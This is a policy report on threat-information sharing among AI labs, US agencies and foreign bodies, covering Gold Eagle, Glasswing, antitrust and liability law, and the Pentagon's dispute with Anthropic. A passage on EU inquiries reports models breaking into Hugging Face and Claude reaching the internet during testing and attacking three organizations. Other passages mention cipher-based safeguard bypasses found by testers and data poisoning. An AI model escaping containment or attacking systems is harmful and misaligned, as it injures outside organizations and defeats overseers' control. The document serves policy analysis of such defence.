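AI models also find flaws in software, and someone has to report them to whoever can fix them. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of how well it could hack. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organizations so they could search their own software for flaws. Its partners at launch included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organizations.

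Glasswing is mainly an arrangement between companies. Anthropic said it was discussing the model's abilities with US officials, but it chose the model's recipients itself, and the project doesn't require partners to send their findings to the government. The 2015 Act covers much of the work, since a company may search its own systems for flaws and report them to the software maker.

Partners agreed to share what they learned so that other organizations could benefit. The partners' main benefit was a head start of about two months before Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards against hacking. That head start is useful to a large company with engineers to spare, but a rural hospital benefits mostly indirectly, when its software vendors fix their products.

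Checking and fixing flaws may now be harder than finding them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by late November and had confirmed fixes for 629, or about 12%. It isn't clear how many of these vulnerabilities came from Glasswing. Some maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic, and some findings were probably recent. Volunteers maintain many such projects, and a model can report flaws much faster than they can check them.

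Anthropic plans to adopt a 30-day disclosure period in January 2027 for the most serious flaws. Such a deadline pressures maintainers to act, but publishing a flaw before they have fixed it also helps attackers.

### Gold Eagle

The government created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to handle the large number of flaws discovered by AI. The same June order made the Treasury responsible for the clearinghouse, which it runs in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline, and said Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank flaws.

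Suppose a lab's model finds a flaw in a free program that thousands of hospitals use to store scans. Under the order, the clearinghouse should check whether someone else is already examining the program, confirm that the flaw is real, decide how urgent it is and coordinate the repair. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), Gold Eagle then passes selected reports to VINCE, a website where people who find flaws can talk privately with those who must fix them. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has run VINCE since 2020, and CISA already uses it to handle flaw reports.

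Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix vulnerabilities. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) also noted that the administration hadn't said which agency would oversee daily operations, how it would protect sensitive data or how Gold Eagle would work with CISA's existing programs. The article described Anthropic as a likely participant because the company had committed to giving federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence.

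The legal position is complicated. The 2015 Act lets a lab share information about a flaw, but its bar on lawsuits generally depends on using the DHS process, and may not cover reports to Gold Eagle because the Treasury leads it. K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that a report sent through Carnegie Mellon's website counts as sharing with the government. If a court treated the university as a private recipient, the bar on lawsuits could still apply, as it does to sharing with an ISAC, but the lab might lose legal privilege over the finding. The safest course is to email the flaw to CISA first, though this works only while the Act is in force.

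The Carnegie Mellon institute that runs VINCE is a federally funded research center, so it has to stay free of conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies. A lab might therefore trust it with a finding that it wouldn't show a security vendor. But the institute must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Defense Department. In 2003, a security company accused the institute's CERT center of passing the company's findings to potential competitors.

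A cybersecurity lawyer warned that submitting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is part of the Treasury, so a bank might be disclosing its weaknesses to its regulator's parent department. An AI lab faces less of this risk when the flaw is in somebody else's software.

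Geller (2026) reported in August, in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that experts thought the government had promised too much but that the clearinghouse could help organizations decide what to fix first. Anthropic's backlog supports the second point, because maintainers with hundreds of reports need to know which flaws attackers are likely to exploit. But ranking the flaws doesn't provide people to fix them. The order came with no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

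It is hard to say how much anyone uses Gold Eagle. After the launch, McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* found that Gold Eagle wasn't open to the public and that it was unclear who would be able to use it. The White House's statement that Gold Eagle has begun to take in reports of flaws is evidence that it exists, but the statement didn't include how many flaws had been reported or repaired.

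### Sharing between labs

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information with each other about threats and vulnerabilities. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information: flaws in AI models and ways around their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or misuse models, and model abilities that could endanger public safety or national security.

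These categories are broader than the 2015 Act's. Under the agreement, a lab could warn the others that its model had become much better at helping with biological weapons, but the Act doesn't protect such a warning. The agreement can require members to keep the warning secret, but it can't stop a customer from suing or exempt members from antitrust law. Their director testified that members still avoided discussing how to counter distillation, so the agreement didn't settle the lawyers' worries.

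No government is a party to the agreement, so officials learn of a warning that one lab gives the others only if somebody passes it on separately. The Forum doesn't appear to publish how many warnings its members exchange.

The July 2025 AI Action Plan (reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*) recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, that could have connected the two sides. It would share intelligence about AI threats to critical infrastructure. DHS would lead it, working with CAISI and the national cyber director, whereas companies run most ISACs for themselves.

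DHS doesn't appear to have opened the center. Neither the June 2026 order nor the announcement of Gold Eagle mentions it, even though both concern AI companies sharing security information with infrastructure operators. Gold Eagle may do part of what the center was meant to do. But it handles flaws in software, and hospitals also need to know how criminals are using AI to attack them. For now, they have to get that information through CISA, the health sector's ISAC or a lab's public reports.

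### The White House Accord and the task force

Two arrangements from the autumn of 2026 get more attention than the older ones but do less to help labs and governments share threat information. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

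The companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported on 3 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The publicly reported commitments don't include telling the government about attacks, flaws or dangerous abilities. An auditor could easily find an attack that a lab hasn't disclosed, but it isn't clear whether the auditor would tell anyone outside the company.

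The new standards might require labs to report serious incidents, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. If the accord became binding, labs would be reporting to a body that could punish them, and their lawyers would probably become as cautious as the phone companies' lawyers.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. The task force will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups, according to the announcement, which Geller quotes. Its leader is Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in August, according to ODNI.

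Clayton's position could help labs get intelligence from the government. The director of national intelligence hears the final appeal when an agency refuses to release a tear line, so Clayton could press the NSA to tell a lab about a plan to steal its weights. The task force is less promising as a place for labs to send information. A lab that goes to Clayton's office before using the DHS process may lose the bar on lawsuits. Foreign customers may also be uneasy if their AI supplier's main contact in Washington is the head of the intelligence agencies.

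A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' concern that without CISA the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. CISA may be involved out of public view, and staff cuts have left it with less to offer than in 2024. The concern is still reasonable, because CISA already knows many of the operators and runs the process that gives them legal protection. If a lab told the task force about an attack on water utilities, someone would still have to contact the utilities, and few other agencies know whom to call.

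### Channels to other governments

The UK AI Security Institute is the foreign body with the most established access to US labs' models. Britain set it up in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI, and like CAISI, it tests models before and after release. In late 2024 the two jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft signed agreements with both on the same day in 2026, and the British agreement was deliberately broader, according to Superintelligence.

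Anthropic says it gave both institutes access to its safeguards at several stages of development, and their testers found ways around them, such as disguising harmful requests with ciphers. One method worked so generally that Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of patching that single weakness. As with ChatGPT Agent, the lab chose what to publish, but a redesign takes enough work to suggest that the finding mattered.

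The 2015 Act doesn't authorize sharing with foreign governments, so a lab that works with the British institute relies on its contract and any other applicable laws. The lack of authorization causes little difficulty when a lab lets testers use its model, but it would matter more if the lab wanted to send them a hacker's conversations, which may contain other people's private information.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dated 9 November 2026, is an attempt to include more governments. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to share alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported. They set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

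Before the Paris signers could act on their promise to share alerts, they would have to agree on what makes an incident serious, whom to tell, how quickly, and how far recipients may pass an alert on. JCDC uses Traffic Light Protocol labels to limit how far alerts are shared, but no public document seems to show that the Paris signers have chosen a system. They would also have to decide what happens when a US lab's alert contains something the US government wants to keep secret, such as a flaw that the NSA is still using.

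## Which parts of the cyber arrangements would work for AI labs

Companies and agencies have spent 28 years working out how to exchange cyber warnings, and AI labs could reuse many of the arrangements. The antitrust exemption, small teams of analysts and security clearances would probably help them most. Liability protection would matter mainly when a lab shares users' conversations. Labs could add an automated feed later.

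| Part | Problem it solves in cyber defense | Do labs have the problem? | Main change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability protection | Lawsuits over monitoring and sharing | Yes, for users' conversations | Cover grave dangers besides hacking, and reports to agencies other than CISA |
| Antitrust exemption | Competitors' fear of lawsuits over working together | Yes, more than most industries | Cover distillation and dangerous abilities |
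| Common data format | Slow exchange among many organizations | Not much among themselves | Shared terms for attacks on models |
| Joint analyst teams | Nobody sees the whole attack | Yes | A host with enough staff |
| Cleared staff and tear lines | Companies can't read intelligence about their attackers | Yes | Clearances that don't depend on defense contracts |
| Industry intermediary | Companies hesitate to hand raw reports to rivals or officials | Partly | Wider membership and a route to the government |

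### The legal protections

A bank can share a malicious server's address while revealing almost nothing about its customers. A lab's best evidence is often what a user typed, so the lab's position is closer to an email provider's. The 2015 Act protects labs that share evidence of hacking, but not evidence that a user wanted help with a biological weapon. The Stored Communications Act already lets providers voluntarily disclose messages to the government in an emergency that threatens someone's life. New legal protection would therefore matter most for less urgent warnings and for warnings to other labs.

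Congress could add a short list of grave dangers to the 2015 Act and extend its bar on lawsuits to reports that labs send to the agencies that test their models. The drawback is that labs could pass on more private conversations and users couldn't sue over it. Requiring evidence of a specific threat before a lab shares a conversation would limit this.

Even broad legal protection wouldn't require a lab to report anything. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored xAI's promises to share information with other companies and governments at 25%. Under its framework, xAI "may notify" law enforcement if it learns of an imminent and very harmful event, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

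People disagree about whether antitrust law stops labs from cooperating. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, calls the legal roadblocks "a myth," because the Justice Department and the FTC have long held that exchanging technical threat data is lawful. On 6 April 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI announced that they would share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. But *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat*, a Business Today article citing Bloomberg, reports that the three companies were unsure how much the law let them share. Just Security adds that the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and that a company asking them about a specific plan often waits months for an answer.

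Exchanging account details and query patterns among labs resembles the cyber sharing that the agencies approved in 2014. But agreeing to refuse the same customers, or to hold back a new model, looks more like a boycott or a limit on output, which courts can condemn without weighing its benefits. Because so few labs make the most capable models, such an agreement could also cover most of the market. An antitrust exemption would be most useful when labs want to act together, but that is also when it would be easiest to abuse.

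*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes the 2015 Act's antitrust exemption as a model, but the exemption hasn't ended companies' antitrust worries about sharing cyber threat information.

### Formats, analysts and clearances

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) needs a standard format because it connects about a hundred organizations. Half a dozen AI labs can share warnings by phone, but they need to agree on what terms such as "distillation" mean. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a common classification of AI security incidents and suggests extending STIX, TAXII and ATT&CK to describe attacks on model weights, training systems and the servers that run models. Labs could use the shared terms immediately to compare cases. An automated feed would become worthwhile once the labs had many warnings to send to outsiders such as hospitals, and it would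 need to include the context that AIS recipients found missing.

Joint analysis suits labs better than most industries. An attacker can spread one operation across several companies' models, as one did in February 2026. A working group of 20 could include an analyst from every leading lab, along with the FBI, the NSA and the main cloud providers.

The group would need a host, and each candidate has a weakness. CISA has the legal process and the contacts but has lost many of its staff. The NSA has the intelligence but also breaks into networks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows the models but doesn't collect intelligence. CISA is probably the best choice if Congress funds enough staff, because a lab that reports there first gets the 2015 Act's full protection.

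Clearances are also more practical when only a few companies need them. Clearing ten people at each of the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum in March 2025 would take 60 clearances, about 3% of the number DHS maintained for the private sector in 2024. Labs can also pass the vetting. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

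A facility clearance supports classified contract work, so a lab that lost its contracts could lose its clearance too. DHS can sponsor clearances for people at infrastructure companies that have no such contracts. Doing the same for labs' security staff would let them receive classified threat briefings whether or not the government buys from their lab. Labs would still need tear lines, the unclassified versions of classified reports, because the engineers who block an attack often won't have clearances.

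### An industry body

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share threat information with each other, but xAI (now SpaceXAI) and smaller developers don't belong, as Just Security notes, and no government takes part. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes an AI-ISAC made up of five leading developers, four data center operators, the NSA, the FBI, CISA and ODNI.

The proposed body would also handle attacks particular to AI, such as data poisoning, in which someone plants material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. The 2015 Act probably protects a warning about an intruder who altered files on a lab's own servers, but whether it protects a warning about someone who posts misleading pages on the public web for labs to collect is less clear.

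Giving four security agencies seats could make companies less frank. Labs might prefer to talk among themselves before sending officials the warnings they agree on. Under the proposal, DHS would create a safe harbor for sharing information about these attacks, but only Congress can bar private antitrust suits.

### A small industry with dangerous information

A leak is less likely and easier to trace with five recipients than with 300, and labs will notice if one of them never contributes. But removing a lab's name from a report may not hide its identity, because each recipient can rule itself out and a detail such as the model's release date may leave only one candidate. Exposure is therefore less likely in a small group but may do the lab more harm, since rivals will know whose failure they are reading about. Labs need enforceable limits on how recipients use a report more than they need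 anonymity.

A lab that reports that its own agent broke into a system, or that a safeguard failed, has more to fear from regulators than a bank that reports being hacked. Limits on how regulators can use these reports would therefore do more to encourage labs to report than they do for banks. The limits are also harder to justify for labs, because they could protect a careless company from the consequences of its own product.

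CIRCIA's compromise, which protects the report but not the underlying incident, would be reasonable for AI labs. An AI law could also deny this protection to a lab that reports late or hides what it knows.

Some AI warnings contain dangerous information. Anyone could misuse a leaked method for getting weapons advice from a model, whereas criminals gain little from a leaked list of servers they already control. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. Labs therefore can't send everyone the same entry, as AIS does. If a model can help design a pathogen, government testers may need to see its answers, another lab may need only the method used to bypass its safeguards, and most hospitals need neither.

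### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government buys and tests AI labs' models, and sometimes acts against the labs. In 2026 it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days, according to Just Security. Anthropic's longer dispute with the Defense Department shows how these roles can damage trust.

In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses." On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services.

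Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March.

The department argued that Anthropic might cause Claude to stop working when the military needed it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, lists three reasons. Anthropic had refused to allow all lawful uses, it could alter the model's guardrails and weights, and one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad.

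Anthropic suggested that the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or "kill switch." It also argued that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the government was retaliating against it for its views. It said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

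Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts reached different conclusions. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and the broader bans as unlawful retaliation. The judge wrote that the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left "trust" as the only objection specific to Anthropic.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority held that the law doesn't require a bad motive, and that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions on AI safety. The dissenting judge thought the law covered only deceptive and subversive acts, and didn't apply to a supplier that openly enforced its own restrictions.

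The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

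Anthropic and the government have continued to cooperate despite the dispute, which wasn't about threat sharing. In August the government was defending the designation in court while discussing work on Mythos with Anthropic. In December Anthropic was one of the two labs that told the government about weaknesses in cryptography.

But the department counted an executive's question to a contractor as evidence against the company. A lab's lawyers could fear the same treatment for a report that its model sometimes ignores instructions. The 2015 Act may not reassure them, because although choosing suppliers isn't among the permitted uses of shared indicators, officials could argue that excluding a risky supplier serves cybersecurity. An AI sharing law could bar agencies from using reports in contract decisions, except when a report describes a flaw in a system the government uses.

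### The European Commission's inquiries

US government promises don't bind other governments. In summer 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. In October, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, asked both companies for more information. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

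*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January and wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU organizations. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Lawyers have questioned whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

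The inquiries give labs a reason to disclose less, but silence isn't necessarily safer, because a victim can go public and a regulator would probably treat concealment more harshly. The inquiries also show that US law can only partly protect a lab that reports. Congress can restrict what US regulators do with the report, but the Commission can still ask the lab for the same facts.

### Proposals for an AI sharing law

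The main voluntary proposal is the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Sen. Adam Schiff's office lists Google and Health-ISAC among its supporters. The Act's advantage is that it would cover both distillation and dangerous abilities, for small developers as well as large ones. Companies that received information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes.

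The best argument against the bill is that rivals could use safety as an excuse to hold back products. The U.S. Senate text keeps their notices to the Justice Department secret, so customers might never learn why a product was late. The Just Security article calls abuse highly unlikely, but it was written by people who helped develop the proposal.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wants the Justice Department and the FTC to write safe harbors for AI safety and security work into their new collaboration guidelines. The agencies could do this without Congress, as they did with their 2014 cyber statement, which came 20 months before the 2015 Act. But guidance can't prevent states or private parties from suing.

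The Internet Governance Project objects that government clearinghouses don't deliver timely information, a problem that neither a new exemption nor new guidance would fix. The record of AIS gives that objection some support.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. Theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. CIRCIA might also cover some labs, depending on CISA's unpublished final rule.

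A legal duty to report applies even to labs that would rather not share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* warns that companies may withhold information from government testers unless the law requires them to provide it, and xAI's "may notify" wording leaves it free not to. But a company that faces penalties has a reason to define incidents narrowly and report only what the rule requires. A duty also works poorly for early suspicions, such as an analyst's hunch that several odd accounts belong to one attacker. Congress could require prompt reports of a few clear events, such as theft of model weights, and protect voluntary sharing of the rest.

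### A lab that catches someone stealing its weights

Suppose a lab notices early on a Saturday that one of its servers is sending a huge file to a rented machine abroad. An intruder has broken in using an engineer's password and a previously unknown flaw in a popular program for running AI models. The lab cuts the connection after about 3% of the model's weights have been sent. That is probably too little to run it, but the intruder may have another way in.

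Under the law in force on 6 December 2026, the lab can search its own network and block the rented machine, but it can't log in to that machine to delete the stolen data. It can email CISA the machine's address, the malware and a description of the flaw, leaving out the engineer's name unless it is directly related to the threat. It can then discuss the same indicators with the FBI and the NSA's AI Security Center without losing the bar on lawsuits. It can also send them to other labs and to the program's maker, which has to write a fix.

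CIRCIA's reporting duty doesn't yet apply, but an AI lab may have to report a security breach to the Pentagon if it is a defense contractor, and to investors if it is a listed company. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to report serious breaches, including theft of model weights, within five days.

The FBI can ask police in the host country to seize the rented machine, and the NSA can check its address against intelligence. If the NSA recognizes a foreign spy service that rents a dozen other machines, it can brief the lab's cleared staff, but the engineers can't block those machines until the NSA releases their addresses. The FBI could request a tear line, but the answer might take a week. Meanwhile, CISA could warn other labs and cloud providers about the first machine, if it had staff available over the weekend.

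Everyone involved would also want to know what the stolen model can do, because the theft is much more urgent if the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The lab could tell CAISI, which may already have tested the model, but the lab's lawyers might object to telling a rival. The Collaboration Act would make the most difference to sharing this information.

| What the lab does | Protection under present law | If the Collaboration Act also passed |
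|---|---|---|
| Sends rivals the address, malware and flaw | Bar on lawsuits and antitrust exemption | Adds a second antitrust exemption |
| Tells rivals what the stolen model can do | None specific to this | Antitrust exemption |
| Agrees with rivals to delay new models until they fix the flaw | Probably none | Antitrust exemption, after written notice to the Justice Department |
| Reports to CISA, then the FBI | The 2015 Act's protections | No change |
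| Asks the NSA for the other addresses | No right to an answer | No change |

A lab whose model was stolen wouldn't need to identify the thief to use the new exemption if the theft created a substantial risk of, for example, a biological weapon. If the model had no such dangerous abilities, the lab might have to link the theft to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

The bill wouldn't replace the 2015 Act. If Congress passed the bill but let the Act expire on 11 December, the lab could still talk to its rivals with antitrust protection, but its email to CISA would lose the Act's protections.
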